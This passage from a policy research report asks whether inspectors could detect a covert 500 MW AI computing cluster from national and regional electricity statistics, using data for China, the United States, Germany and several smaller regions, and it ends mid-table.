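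For China, The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* puts data centers at 1.68% of national electricity use. On the 2025 total, that is 174 TWh, or an average of 20,000 MW. A 500 MW cluster would add 2.5% to data center consumption but only 0.042% to all Chinese demand, so it should be easier to detect in the data center figures, at least in principle. But the sector is also growing much faster than the rest of the economy. Consumption in "internet and related services" rose by more than 30% in 2025, according to the State Council of China, and an additional 2.5% would be hard to distinguish from ordinary growth. Wang and colleagues report that Chinese grid companies often learn of a new data center only when its developer requests a connection, and then rely on the power demand that the developer declares.

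The EU has gone further and, since 2024, has required larger data centers (currently 500 kilowatts and above) to report their energy use. The reports aren't directly linked to electricity meters, so an inspector would need the utility's help to check a declaration against a meter reading.

As of mid-2026, the United States had no standard federal or state requirement to report data centers' electricity use. Maksimov's *Information Is Power*, also published by ARI, explains that developers tell the utility the maximum power they need when they apply for a connection, but nobody collects standardized figures on what they use afterward. Of 13 large operators that Masanet and colleagues examined in 2024, only Google published the electricity use of its AI hardware, and only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centers' electricity use separately from the rest of the company's.

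On May 4, 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the reliability of the continent's power grids, issued its highest-level alert about computing loads and called first for detailed information on them to be collected. Maksimov wants Congress to make the EIA run a mandatory survey, with separate figures for cooling, computing equipment, AI training and everyday use of AI models. For now, planners work from projections such as one by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which has data centers using between 6.7% and 12% of US electricity by 2028. At present consumption, the gap between those shares is about 220 TWh, the same amount that the EIA couldn't account for in 2024.

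A mandatory survey would not list a covert cluster, because its owner would be unlikely to report it. The survey would still help an inspector, since knowing more precisely how much electricity declared data centers use leaves less of a year's growth in demand unexplained.

### Can a cheating state simply change the figures?

Most of the figures discussed so far come from the government under inspection or from companies that answer to it. A government willing to hide a cluster might also be willing to publish false statistics, and refining the analyst's model would not solve that problem.

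A large country could hide a cluster by falsifying its total only slightly. To remove a 500 MW cluster from its 2025 consumption, China would have to subtract 4.4 TWh from 10,368 TWh. It reported growth of 5.0%, and the subtraction would lower that rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, which is about 10 TWh. In Albania the same cluster would use more than half the country's recorded supply, and removing it from consumption would leave a large amount of generation or imports unexplained.

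Statistical law gives an inspector little protection against false figures, because it is meant to stop firms from deceiving the state. The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Statistics' *能源、水统计报表制度* (2026), a manual for firms that file energy and water returns, cites fines of up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000, or slightly more than the price of two H100 chips) for false or incomplete data in serious cases. Such a fine may deter an ordinary factory from misreporting, but not a company that misreports on the government's orders.

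Guan, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories*, calculated China's 2010 carbon dioxide emissions from the national energy statistics and again from the provincial ones. The provincial figures gave a total 1.4 billion tonnes higher, a difference about as large as Japan's annual emissions. Most of the gap came from coal use in coal washing and manufacturing. National and provincial electricity totals should agree much more closely, because two companies carry most of China's electricity, while coal passes through thousands of mines, washing plants and traders. Even so, a mismatch should not be treated as proof of a hidden load, since a gap this large arose without any covert project.

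Ember's provincial data can't be used for this comparison, because Ember rescales its monthly estimates so that the provinces add up to the national total for every fuel. The bureau's provincial data are also noisy, especially where generation is small, so Ember pulls each province's correction toward the national average. This smoothing is sensible for tracking the energy transition, but it reduces the local oddities an inspector is looking for. For the annual provincial data, Ember warns that the sum can differ slightly from the national figure because the two come from different sources.

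Research on manipulated statistics has mostly used electricity figures as a reliable check on other figures, as did the economists whom Wasil and colleagues cite. Jeremy Wallace (2016), in *Juking the Stats?*, compared economic growth with electricity growth in Chinese provinces and found that the gap between them widened in years when the provincial leadership changed. He concluded that officials had probably inflated growth figures when their careers most depended on them. They had less reason to alter the electricity figures, which attracted less attention. If foreign inspectors studied provincial electricity data under an AI agreement, officials would have more reason to alter it, so the data may not remain as reliable as it has been.

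Governments can also stop publishing a statistic. China suspended its youth unemployment rate in August 2023, after a run of record highs, and resumed it the following January with a definition that excluded students. A change of definition, even an innocent one, can damage a data series as much as a gap. China's reported rural electricity use fell from 971.7 TWh in 2020 to 673.6 TWh in 2021, a drop of 298 TWh, which equals an average load of 34,000 MW. When a reader asked why, the National Bureau of Statistics of China (2024) explained that it had switched to another source and a narrower definition.

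Democracies routinely withhold some electricity figures. Sweden has classed its 2024 electricity use in iron and steel and in non-ferrous metals as confidential, and merged it into a general industrial category. Britain combines two classes of power producer where separate figures would reveal data about fewer than three companies. The IEA's catch-all category for other uses includes military consumption. Confidentiality rules are meant to protect information about single large customers, so an inspector can't treat every missing figure as a sign of guilt.

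### What the balance can catch

Suppose a region records 100 TWh of use and a statistical difference of 1 TWh. A 500 MW cluster then starts up and uses 4.4 TWh in its first full year. The table shows how the accounts would look in TWh, ignoring the small extra losses the cluster would cause.

| | No cluster | Cluster billed as an ordinary customer | Cluster missing from recorded use | Cluster missing from generation and use |
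|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 101.0 | 105.4 | 105.4 | 101.0 |
| Imports | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Recorded use | 100.0 | 104.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Exports | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Losses | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Statistical difference | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.4 | 1.0 |

The cluster shows up in the balance only if recorded generation includes its electricity and recorded use does not. The statistical difference then rises from 1.0 to 5.4 TWh. The IEA's *Understanding and using the energy balance* recommends checking for large statistical differences because they may indicate errors in the data. This check works best where figures for supply and use come from separate sources, as in the United States, though there the excess would appear under "losses and unaccounted for". In accounts like Shanghai's, where use equals supply exactly, the statistical difference is always zero, so the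 check can't reveal the cluster.

If the cluster pays its electricity bills under an inconspicuous company name, the accounts balance and every entry is true. The inspector can then test only the part of total use that known causes don't explain. If the cluster runs on an undeclared power plant, or if officials remove the same amount from generation and use, the published accounts are identical to those of a region with no cluster.

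Evidence from outside the electricity accounts can sometimes resolve the uncertainty. For example, a country's electricity exports should match the imports its neighbors record, and its government can't alter their records. But trade figures differ even between friendly countries. The IEA reports discrepancies between American and Mexican figures from 2013 onward, and between American and Canadian ones from 2016. Turkey records its electricity trade with Albania as the quantities contracted, which may differ from the quantities that flowed. Within a country, transfers between provinces should cancel out, so if a province understated what it received, its figures wouldn't match the sending province's, unless the central government altered both.

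Electricity figures can also be checked against industrial output. Officials could record the cluster's 4.4 TWh as aluminum smelting, which uses roughly 13.5 megawatt-hours per tonne. That much electricity would make about 325,000 tonnes of metal. China made 45 million tonnes in 2025, so its smelters would appear 0.7% less efficient than they were. That difference is too small to notice nationally, but the same 4.4 TWh would stand out in a province with one or two smelters whose output the inspector knew.

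Fuel statistics are harder to use to detect the cluster. A coal-fired power station would burn around 2 million tonnes of coal a year to run it, or 0.04% of China's production. The statistics bureau reported 2025 coal output as 4.83 billion tonnes in its monthly series and 4.85 billion in its annual communiqué, a difference of about ten times the coal needed for the cluster.

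## How much does demand vary from year to year, and how much can be explained?

Over the past decade, annual growth in electricity demand typically differed from its average by about 18,700 MW in China and 9,800 MW in the United States. Weather and the economy explain part of this variation, but the unexplained part is still many times larger than a 500 MW cluster. In Iceland, the same cluster would be far larger than any normal yearly change.

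### Ten years of growth rates

| Year | China | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 2017 | 6.6% | −1.0% | 0.2% |
| 2018 | 8.5% | 3.6% | −1.2% |
| 2019 | 4.5% | −1.2% | −2.9% |
| 2020 | 3.1% | −2.5% | −3.4% |
| 2021 | 10.3% | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| 2022 | 3.6% | 3.2% | −3.9% |
| 2023 | 6.7% | −1.3% | −5.6% |
| 2024 | 6.8% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 5.0% | 2.1% | −0.6% |

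The American rates are calculated from the annual sales to final customers in EIA's *Electric Power Monthly* (2026). The German rates are for gross consumption, which includes grid losses, and come from *Bruttostromerzeugung in Deutschland nach Energieträgern* (2026) by AG Energiebilanzen, the working group that compiles Germany's energy balances. The Chinese rates are the ones officials announced after each year ended, as reported in sources such as China Energy Portal's *2016 summary electric power statistics*, S&P Global's *CHINA DATA* (2023) and Xinhua's *China's power use up 6.8 pct in 2024* (2025).

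For China, announced growth rates are more reliable than rates calculated from the published totals, because officials revise the totals. *Manufacturing, services power up electricity consumption in 2018* (Zheng, 2019) gives consumption in 2018 as 6,840 TWh. S&P Global (2022) reported that consumption in 2021 was 8,312.8 TWh, 14.7% above the 2019 level, which implies about 7,250 TWh in 2019. Growth in 2019 calculated from these totals is 6.0%, but the announced rate was 4.5%. The difference is about 100 TWh, or an average of 11,400 MW over the year.

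Other series contain worse breaks. In FRED's *Production*, a table from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database, Chinese electricity production jumps 13.4% in 2016, when consumption grew 5.0%. An analyst who missed the break would greatly overestimate how much Chinese demand varies.

Guangzhou, the capital of Guangdong, is an example of a smaller region, though its demand of 120.5 TWh in 2023 was larger than that of many countries. The city's totals from the Guangzhou Bureau of Statistics imply that demand grew 9.6% in 2017. The bureau's *Elasticity Ratio of Energy Consumption* gives 5.6%, though the two sources agree for the years before and after. The difference is 3.3 TWh, an average of 370 MW, so a change of definition or a correction in a single city's statistics can look like a covert cluster. The calculations below use 5.6%.

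The next table gives the mean and standard deviation of annual demand growth. It also shows each standard deviation as an average load, based on the latest year's demand. For Germany, the standard deviation is 2.43% of 526.3 TWh, which is 12.8 TWh over a year, or an average load of about 1,460 MW.

| Place and period | Mean growth, without 2020–21 | Standard deviation, without 2020–21 | As average load | Standard deviation, all years | As average load |
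|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2016–2025 | 5.8% | 1.6% | 18,700 MW | 2.2% | 26,400 MW |
| United States, 2016–2025 | 1.0% | 2.1% | 9,800 MW | 2.2% | 10,300 MW |
| Germany, 2016–2025 | −1.5% | 2.4% | 1,460 MW | 2.7% | 1,610 MW |
| Guangzhou, 2014–2023 | 4.9% | 2.9% | 400 MW | 4.0% | 560 MW |

The main figures leave out 2020 and 2021 because the pandemic explains why demand fell and recovered, and analysts would not look for a cluster in those years. Leaving them out hardly changes the American result, but it lowers China's standard deviation by more than a quarter. It also makes the test look slightly better than it is, since an analyst can't exclude the next shock before it happens.

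Eight or ten growth rates are a small sample. If growth follows a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere between two-thirds and twice the figure calculated from eight years. The choice of period also matters. Enerdata puts China's demand growth in 2015 at only 0.5%, after steel and cement output fell. Including that year raises China's standard deviation from 1.6% to 2.3%. Extending the US series back to 2013 with the older sales figures in EIA's *Table 2.5. Sales of Electricity to Ultimate Customers* lowers its standard deviation from 2.1% to 1.8%.

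Germany has the longest of these series, with annual totals going back to 1990 in *Bruttostromverbrauch* (2026), from the federal environment agency (Umweltbundesamt). The standard deviation of annual growth since then is 2.5%, almost the same as in the past decade. The largest swings came with the financial crisis, when consumption fell by 6.1% in 2009 and rose by 6.0% the next year. The fall was about 38 TWh, nearly nine times what a 500 MW cluster uses in a year.

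### Taking out the weather

Weather is the easiest cause to correct for, because thermometers record it independently of the electricity system. It can affect even global demand. The world used 4.4% more electricity in 2024, when intense heat waves raised consumption, but only about 3% more in 2025, according to IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*.

Analysts usually measure weather in degree days. They choose a base temperature, 65°F (18.3°C) in the United States, at which a building needs neither heating nor cooling. A day that averages 8.3°C adds 10 heating degree days, and one that averages 28.3°C adds 10 cooling degree days. Analysts add up the degree days over a month or year and, for a whole country, weight each place by its population.

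The next step is a regression, which estimates how strongly demand has responded to each influence in the past. A simple version is

E = a + b·t + h·HDD + c·CDD + g·A + e,

where E is the electricity used in a period, t is time, HDD and CDD are heating and cooling degree days, and A is a measure of economic activity. The regression chooses a, b, h, c and g to fit past demand as closely as possible, and e is the residual. Analysts usually fit it to monthly or daily data, since ten annual totals are too few to estimate five coefficients well.

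The analyst then replaces the actual weather with typical weather:

normalized demand = E − h·(HDD − normal HDD) − c·(CDD − normal CDD).

Suppose a region used 102 TWh in a hot year that had 100 more cooling degree days than normal and 50 fewer heating degree days. If each cooling degree day adds 0.02 TWh and each heating degree day adds 0.004 TWh, the heat raised demand by 2.0 TWh and the mild winter reduced it by 0.2 TWh. Normalized demand is therefore 100.2 TWh. If the true cooling coefficient were 10% higher, normalized demand would be 100.0 TWh. The 0.2 TWh error is equivalent to an average load of 23 MW, and it would be 230 MW in a region ten times as large.

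"Normal" weather usually means an average over the past 10 to 30 years. In a warming climate, a 30-year average describes winters colder and summers cooler than people now experience, so nearly every recent year needs a correction in the same direction. This matters when comparing demand with a forecast, but not when comparing two years using the same normal and the same coefficients, because the normal cancels out.

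Errors in the coefficients do not cancel out. As households buy air conditioners, each hot day adds more demand than it did before, so a coefficient estimated from the past ten years will be too low. The analyst will then find unexplained growth in every hot summer. Degree days also ignore humidity, which makes air conditioners use more electricity at the same temperature, and they treat 27 scattered hot days the same as 27 in a row. Shanghai had 27 hot days in a row from August 6, 2025. According to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, the city had 54 hot days that year, and its summer peak rose by 4.6% to 42,160 MW. Cloudy months also reduce the output of rooftop solar panels, which raises purchases from the grid even if the temperature is normal.

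Demand figures also need to be corrected for leap years. China Electricity Council's *2024 年电力行业经济运行报告* (2025) gives quarterly growth rates of 9.8%, 6.5%, 7.6% and 3.6% for 2024. The council attributes the high first-quarter growth partly to cold weather and the leap year, and the low fourth-quarter growth partly to a warm winter. A leap day adds about 0.27% to a year's consumption. In China in 2024 that was 27 TWh, about as much as six 500 MW clusters would use in a year. An analyst can correct for the leap day almost exactly, but the test would be unreliable without that correction.

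Demand still varies considerably after correcting for working days. Irrgang (2025), of the German energy industry association BDEW, compares each month of 2024 and 2025 with the same month a year earlier, after adjusting for working days. The changes range from −2.3% to +4.1%, with a standard deviation of about 2.0%, or 1,200 MW. A 500 MW cluster would raise one month's figure by less than half that standard deviation. Using twelve months of data instead of one helps, but less than twelve independent measurements would, because neighboring months tend to have similar changes. For example, demand was 2.7% to 4.1% higher than a year earlier in every month from May to September 2024.

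BDEW's *Die Energieversorgung 2025* (2025) reports that Germany's primary energy consumption, which covers all fuels as well as electricity, fell by 0.1% in 2025 but rose by 0.2% after correction for weather and the calendar. The correction of 0.3 percentage points amounts to 32 petajoules, or 8.8 TWh. The same percentage of German electricity use would be 1.6 TWh, an average of 180 MW. That is small compared with Germany's usual year-to-year changes in electricity use, so weather can't be the main reason for them.

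French demand is more sensitive to temperature because so many homes there have electric heating. The French grid operator, RTE, has long used the rule of thumb that winter demand rises by about 2,400 MW for each degree Celsius the temperature falls. An error of 0.2 degrees in a winter month's effective temperature would therefore shift the estimate by 480 MW. RTE publishes weather-corrected figures for demand, the American grid operator PJM for peak demand, and the British energy department for primary energy. An inspector can work out the size of the correction from such figures, but needs the model behind them to estimate the correction's error.

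Electricity sales to American households give a rough check on how much of the variation is due to weather. Heating and cooling are the largest uses of electricity in American homes, so these sales follow the weather closely. Excluding the pandemic years, the standard deviation of their annual growth since 2016 is 3.4%, compared with 1.6% for sales to all other customers. In 2018, households accounted for 90 TWh of the 136 TWh total increase. In 2023, their use fell by 59 TWh, while all other customers' use rose by 6 TWh.

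A covert cluster would presumably be a commercial or industrial customer, so an inspector can leave household sales out of the total and use them as a thermometer instead. For the eight non-pandemic years, the best-fitting line is

growth in other sales = 0.92% + 0.34 × growth in household sales.

This explains half of the remaining variance and leaves a residual standard deviation of 1.2%. On non-household sales of 2,543 TWh, that is 31 TWh, or 3,600 MW, compared with 9,800 MW for the uncorrected total. Household sales are an imperfect measure of the weather because they also depend on population, electric cars and rooftop solar panels. A good monthly model with degree days might do better, but it would have to cut the typical error to about a seventh of its current size to match a 500 MW load.

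### Economic activity and trend

In the long run, economic growth raises demand and better efficiency lowers it. In the United States, the two effects have often nearly balanced. According to EIA's *Electricity explained*, national consumption fell in only 12 of the years between 1950 and 2025, nine of them after 2007. When the trend is nearly flat, an ordinary change in the weather can determine whether demand rises or falls.

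China's electricity demand has never been flat for long. Analysts usually relate it to gross domestic product (GDP) through elasticity, the growth of electricity use divided by the growth of GDP. Elasticity isn't stable, so an inspector can't simply predict demand from GDP and treat the difference as suspicious. Hu reports in the Securities Times article *近十年单位GDP电耗下降18% 经济低碳化成效渐显* that elasticity was above 1 in every year from 2000 to 2011 except 2008 and 2009. It has often been above 1 since 2018 too, though the economy has grown much more slowly. Yicai (2025) reported that electricity use rose by 6.8% and GDP by 5% in 2024.

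Shi Xunpeng, an energy economist whom Hu interviewed, gives two reasons. Factories and vehicles are switching from other fuels to electricity, and the economy is moving toward new industries that use a lot of it, including data centers. Solar equipment makers, for example, increased their electricity use almost ninefold in four years, and used 35 TWh between March and December 2023, an average of 4,800 MW. This legal industry added as much demand as several large covert clusters within a few years, and a model based on GDP alone would have left much of that growth unexplained.

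Regressing the eight non-pandemic growth rates for China on official GDP growth lowers the standard deviation only from 1.6% to about 1.5%. That leaves 156 TWh unexplained, or an average of 17,800 MW. A better model would use the output of steel, aluminum, cement and chemicals, since electricity use per tonne of aluminum is more predictable than electricity use per yuan of GDP.

GDP explains more in Guangzhou, at least if the sample includes the pandemic. For 2015 to 2022, it explains half of the variance in the city's demand growth and leaves an unexplained standard deviation of 3.3%, down from 4.3%. Without 2020 and 2021, the reduction is only from 2.8% to 2.4%, and six years are very few for such an estimate. The result is similar for the coastal province of Fujian between 1990 and 2000, when demand grew by about 11% a year and GDP reduces the standard deviation from 4.2% to 3.5%. The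 Fujian Bureau of Statistics' *Elasticity Ratio of Energy Consumption* lists electricity growth and elasticity, from which GDP growth can be calculated.

The trend is now a large source of error, mainly because of declared data centers. American commercial customers bought 42.5 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024, an average increase of 4,900 MW. BIC Magazine reported that the EIA expected demand on the main Texas grid to grow by an average of 11% a year in 2025 and 2026. In a region that uses 500 TWh a year, a forecast error of one percentage point is 5 TWh, which is more than a 500 MW cluster uses in a year.

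Forecasts are a fair test of how well experts understand demand, because forecasters can't adjust their models to fit the outcome. The EIA forecast that national sales would grow by 2.2% in 2025, and they grew by 2.1%. The error of about 5 TWh, or 550 MW, was unusually small, but it was still larger than the demand of a 500 MW cluster. The EIA's forecast for 2026 fell by 19 TWh, or 2,200 MW, in five months, from 4,267 TWh in December (Reuters, *US power use to reach record highs in 2025 and 2026*, 2025) to 4,248 TWh in May (Reuters, *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027*, 2026).

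The China Electricity Council forecasts annual demand growth only to within a range of one percentage point. Even in July 2025, it expected growth of 5% to 6% for that year, according to *China Electricity Council forecasts a 5% to 6% year-on-year growth* (2025). The outcome was 5.0%. The council gave the same range for 2026 (China Daily, 2026). One percentage point of Chinese demand is about 100 TWh a year, enough to run more than twenty 500 MW clusters.

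### Why small regions are noisier in percent but quieter in megawatts

In percentage terms, growth in electricity demand varies almost twice as much in Guangzhou as in China as a whole, but the variation is 400 MW in Guangzhou and 18,700 MW nationally. Adding regions together increases the variation in megawatts but reduces it as a percentage, because some regional changes cancel out. For example, one city may have a hot summer or lose a steel mill while another has a cool summer or gains a factory.

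Suppose a country consists of N regions with equal demand, each with a residual whose standard deviation is s megawatts. If the residuals are independent, the national standard deviation is s × √N. With 25 regions and a standard deviation of 400 MW in each, it is 2,000 MW. That is five times the standard deviation for one region, but national demand is 25 times as large, so the percentage variation is a fifth of each region's.

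Real regions are not independent, because they share recessions, holidays and often weather. If every pair of regions has a correlation of r, the national standard deviation becomes

s × √(N × (1 + (N − 1) × r)).

With a correlation of r = 0.3 between regions, the 25 regions have a combined standard deviation of about 5,700 MW, compared with 2,000 MW if they were uncorrelated. If r were 1, the regions' variations would not cancel at all, and the combined standard deviation would be 10,000 MW.

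Growth in electricity use appears to be substantially correlated across Chinese regions. China uses 86 times as much electricity as Guangzhou. If it consisted of 86 regions like Guangzhou that varied independently, its growth would have a standard deviation of only 0.3%. The actual figure of 1.6% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between regions. This estimate is rough because the two series cover slightly different years and other regions differ from Guangzhou. Still, it suggests that an inspector could improve a provincial test by comparing the province with its neighbors, which removes the movements they share.

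A cluster draws the same number of megawatts wherever it is, so the inspector should look for it in the smallest region with reliable figures. Combining tests across many regions raises further problems. A cluster can also become harder to detect as a region's demand grows. Fujian used 40 TWh in 2000 and 231 TWh in 2018, according to the Fujian Bureau of Statistics' *Electricity Balance Sheet*. A standard deviation of 4%, about what the province had in the 1990s, would be 180 MW at the 2000 level of demand and 1,060 MW at the 2018 level.

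### A 500 MW load against the residual

The table gives detection ratios for a 500 MW cluster (4.38 TWh a year) that runs all year and was absent the year before.

| Place | Annual demand | Residual | Residual in TWh | As average load | Detection ratio | Detection probability at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10,368 TWh | 1.5% | 156 | 17,800 MW | 0.03 | 5% |
| India | 1,700 TWh | 2% (assumed) | 34 | 3,900 MW | 0.13 | 6% |
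| United States, without households | 2,543 TWh | 1.2% | 31 | 3,600 MW | 0.14 | 7% |
| Germany | 526 TWh | 2.4% | 12.8 | 1,460 MW | 0.34 | 10% |
| Guangzhou | 121 TWh | 2.4% | 2.9 | 330 MW | 1.5 | 44% |
| Ireland | 32 TWh | 2% (assumed) | 0.64 | 73 MW | 6.8 | over 99% |
| Iceland | 20 TWh | 3% (assumed) | 0.60 | 68 MW | 7.3 | over 99% |

None of these residuals is an official figure. The Chinese, American, German and Guangzhou residuals come from the calculations above. China's and Guangzhou's correct for GDP but not weather, America's uses households as a stand-in for weather, and Germany's corrects only for average growth. The residuals for India, Ireland and Iceland are assumptions, but plausible errors in them would not change the result. India's detection ratio would reach 2 only if its residual were as low as 0.13%. Ireland's would fall to 2 or below only if its residual were at least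 6.8%, and Iceland's only if its residual were at least 11%.

A better model would help most in Germany. Much of the variation in Germany's figures comes from 2022 and 2023, when energy prices soared after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and industry cut production. If adding data on prices and industrial output to the model reduced the residual to 1%, the detection ratio would rise to 0.83, but the test would still detect the cluster only 21% of the time.

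In the large case, the United States in 2025, household sales grew by 2.17%, so the fitted line predicts growth of 0.92% + 0.34 × 2.17%, or about 1.65%, in all other sales. On the 2024 total of 2,493 TWh, that is 41.0 TWh. The actual increase was 50.5 TWh, which leaves 9.5 TWh unexplained, an average of 1,080 MW. Two 500 MW clusters would account for nearly all of it. But the residual has a standard deviation of 31.4 TWh, and an excess of less than a third of that is no reason for suspicion. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test raises an alarm only when the excess passes 1.645 × 31.4, or about 52 TWh.

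A covert cluster would have an even chance of being detected if it drew an average of about 5,900 MW, three times the load of Plan A's median cluster on H100 servers. That figure treats the line and the residual as known exactly, but they are estimated from eight observations. Allowing for the small sample raises the threshold to about 7,400 MW. The same test for China, without that allowance, gives a threshold of 29,000 MW.

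Iceland uses only about 20 TWh a year, so a residual of 3% is 0.6 TWh. That is small enough for the inspector to use a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%, which puts the limit at 2.326 × 0.6, or 1.4 TWh. A 500 MW cluster raises demand by 4.38 TWh, more than three times the limit. The test would miss it only if other demand were about 3 TWh below expectation in the same year.

If demand followed a bell curve, such a shortfall would be almost impossible, but a few aluminum smelters use most of Iceland's electricity, and a smelter can stop overnight. At 13.5 megawatt-hours per tonne, closing one that makes 220,000 tonnes a year would offset enough of the cluster's load to prevent an alarm. The inspector would therefore need to check the smelters' output before concluding from a year without an alarm that there is no cluster. In Ireland, declared data centers already use more than a fifth of metered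 electricity. A new declared data center drawing several hundred megawatts would set off the same alarm as a covert cluster, so the inspector would have to subtract its consumption before running the test.

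## How late do the figures arrive, and does waiting help?

Grid operators publish some demand figures within an hour, while final annual statistics take nine months to about two years. An inspector who waits collects more evidence, but slow changes in the economy also accumulate and can look like a cluster's electricity use. In a mid-sized region, a 500 MW cluster would typically run for eight months or longer before a statistical test raised an alarm, and in that time it could train several large models.

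### From one hour to two years

*Information on total load*, an article of the EU's regulation on electricity market data, sets the shortest deadline, giving operators one hour to publish the load in each bidding zone. A bidding zone is an area with a single wholesale price, often a whole country. ENTSO-E puts the figures online. In the United States, the EIA (2020) also publishes hourly demand after an hour, and adds figures for parts of the largest grid areas a day or two later.

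Such data can reveal a large, sudden change within days. On March 23, 2020, the grid operator PJM reported that evening peaks on March 17–19 had been about 5%, or several thousand megawatts, lower than expected. The cause was known, since the pandemic had closed schools and offices. Smaller changes are harder to find in the American hourly data, which don't separate households from businesses and leave out demand that a site meets with its own generators. The EIA also publishes the data as they come in, including errors.

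China also publishes its national total quickly. China Daily's *China's power use up 10.4% in October* (2025) appeared on November 21, three weeks after the month ended, and S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026) dates the annual announcement to January 17. American monthly sales figures take about eight weeks. EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026), for example, came out on October 23 with data for August.

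International compilations are slower because governments must first submit their figures. The IEA's *MES questionnaire reporting instructions* (2024) gives countries two months to submit monthly figures, and the agency publishes in the middle of the following month. According to the IEA's *Monthly Electricity Statistics* (2025), the series for China covers only production. China also reports January and February together and the IEA estimates the split, so an inspector could not tell from the result which of the two months a cluster had started in.

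| Series | Delay after the period ends |
|---|---|
| ENTSO-E hourly load | up to 1 hour |
| EIA hourly demand | 1 hour (1–2 days for sub-regions) |
| China, national annual consumption | 2–3 weeks |
| China, national monthly consumption | about 3 weeks |
| Chinese provinces, monthly consumption | roughly 3–8 weeks, where published |
| EIA monthly sales, by state and sector | about 8 weeks |
| IEA monthly production and trade | about 2½ months |
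| China Electricity Council annual report | 6–7 months |
| IEA provisional annual supply, OECD countries | 6–7 months |
| EIA final annual sales, by state and utility | about 9 months |
| Chinese statistical yearbooks, including provincial energy balances | roughly 9–18 months |
| IEA complete annual data | about 16 months |
| UN energy statistics | about 2 years |

The entries for Chinese provinces, Chinese yearbooks and the UN are approximate because release dates vary. The date for the China Electricity Council comes from Zhitong Finance's *Electricity consumption is expected to increase by 5%-6% year-on-year in 2026* (2026), which reported that the council released its annual report on July 14. The slower sources often have the detail an inspector needs most, such as sales by individual utility or a province's energy balance.

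Even final figures are sometimes revised. The EIA (2026) released its final power-plant data for 2024 in September 2025 and a corrected version in January 2026.

### Revisions larger than the cluster

The first annual figure can be wrong by several times the consumption of a 500 MW cluster. The next table compares early and later totals. The American figures for 2021 to 2023 come from the EIA's own comparison. The American comparison for 2025 is between the total the EIA was still publishing in August 2026 and the final total in its *Total Electric Power Industry Summary Statistics, 2025 and 2024*.

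| Total | First figure | Later figure | Revision | As average load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2021 | 3,794.5 TWh | 3,805.9 TWh | +11.3 TWh | 1,290 MW |
| United States, 2022 | 3,909.1 TWh | 3,927.2 TWh | +18.1 TWh | 2,070 MW |
| United States, 2023 | 3,861.3 TWh | 3,874.3 TWh | +12.9 TWh | 1,470 MW |
| United States, 2025 | 4,058.0 TWh | 4,079.9 TWh | +21.9 TWh | 2,500 MW |
| China, 2024 | 9,852 TWh | about 9,875 TWh | about +22 TWh | about 2,500 MW |

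China's revision is inferred from two official announcements. Officials first announced 9,852 TWh for 2024. A year later they announced 10,368.2 TWh for 2025 and described it as growth of 5.0%, which implies that they had raised the 2024 total to about 9,875 TWh. Because the growth rate is rounded, the revision could be anywhere from 18 to 27 TWh.

All four American revisions were upward, by an average of 1,830 MW, so an inspector could add that amount to the first estimate. The revisions vary around that average with a standard deviation of about 550 MW, slightly more than the cluster draws. This is small compared with the 3,600 MW residual for American non-household demand, so better first estimates would hardly improve the national test.

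Revisions can still change how suspicious a particular year looks. On the preliminary figures, American non-household sales in 2025 grew by 9.5 TWh more than expected from household sales. On the final figures, using the same fitted line, the excess is 24.6 TWh. The difference averages 1,700 MW, as much as three or four covert clusters would draw, and comes entirely from better data. Even the larger excess is well below the 52 TWh needed for an alarm.

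Figures for individual sectors change more. In 2023 the EIA raised its figure for commercial sales by 33.2 TWh and lowered its figure for industrial sales by 15.7 TWh, probably in part because utilities had put customers in the wrong category. The EIA first reported that commercial sales grew by 2.9% in 2025, but its final table shows 3.6%. Commercial sales include the electricity sold to most data centers, so an inspector would watch this series closely and have to allow for an error of 1,000 MW or more.

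Scaling the monthly data to match the annual survey can also obscure when a cluster started, because the EIA multiplies all twelve monthly figures for a state and sector by the same ratio. Suppose a 500 MW cluster starts on July 1 and the monthly sample misses it. If the annual survey includes the 2.2 TWh the cluster used, the correction spreads that electricity over the whole year, adding an average of about 250 MW to each month and removing the sudden rise in July. Billing periods have a smaller effect on the apparent starting date, because utilities report sales for periods of 28 to 35 days that don't match calendar months.

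After the data are final, the agency normally considers a revision only if it would change the national figure by at least 1%, and leaves smaller ones to an office director's judgment. One percent of US electricity sales averages about 4,700 MW.

### When more months help

A cluster that starts up and keeps running causes a lasting step in demand. If the errors in different months are independent, high and low months tend to cancel, and the average of n months has a standard deviation of

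s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation for one month. Four months of data halve the error, and it takes sixteen to halve it again.

Averaging the American monthly figures over a year leaves a much larger error than their month-to-month variation suggests. From March 2025 to June 2026, the year-on-year change in non-household sales varied from month to month with a standard deviation of about 2,900 MW, and one month's deviation was almost uncorrelated with the next. If this variation were the only source of error, a twelve-month average would have an error of only about 830 MW, but the annual residual for the same sales was 3,600 MW. Most of that residual comes from slow changes, such as a recession or a boom in data centers, which shift demand for a year or more at a time. Sixteen months of data are too few to show these changes, and averaging the months within a year does not remove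 them.

Demand drifts when each shock persists and new ones keep adding to it. In the extreme case, where demand consists only of such shocks, the only useful evidence is the jump in demand when the cluster starts. Every later month contains the cluster's load plus more drift, so waiting doesn't make the cluster easier to detect.

Real demand has both kinds of error. Take an invented region that uses 100 TWh a year, an average of 11,400 MW. Its monthly figures have independent errors with a standard deviation of 200 MW, and underlying demand also drifts, with a new permanent shift each month whose standard deviation is 30 MW. The analyst compares the average of the n months before a suspected start with the average of the n months after it. The difference has a standard deviation of

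√(2 × 200² / n + 30² × (2n² + 1) / (3n)).

The first term shrinks as n grows, but the second gets larger.

| Months on each side | Error without drift | Error with drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 283 MW | 284 MW |
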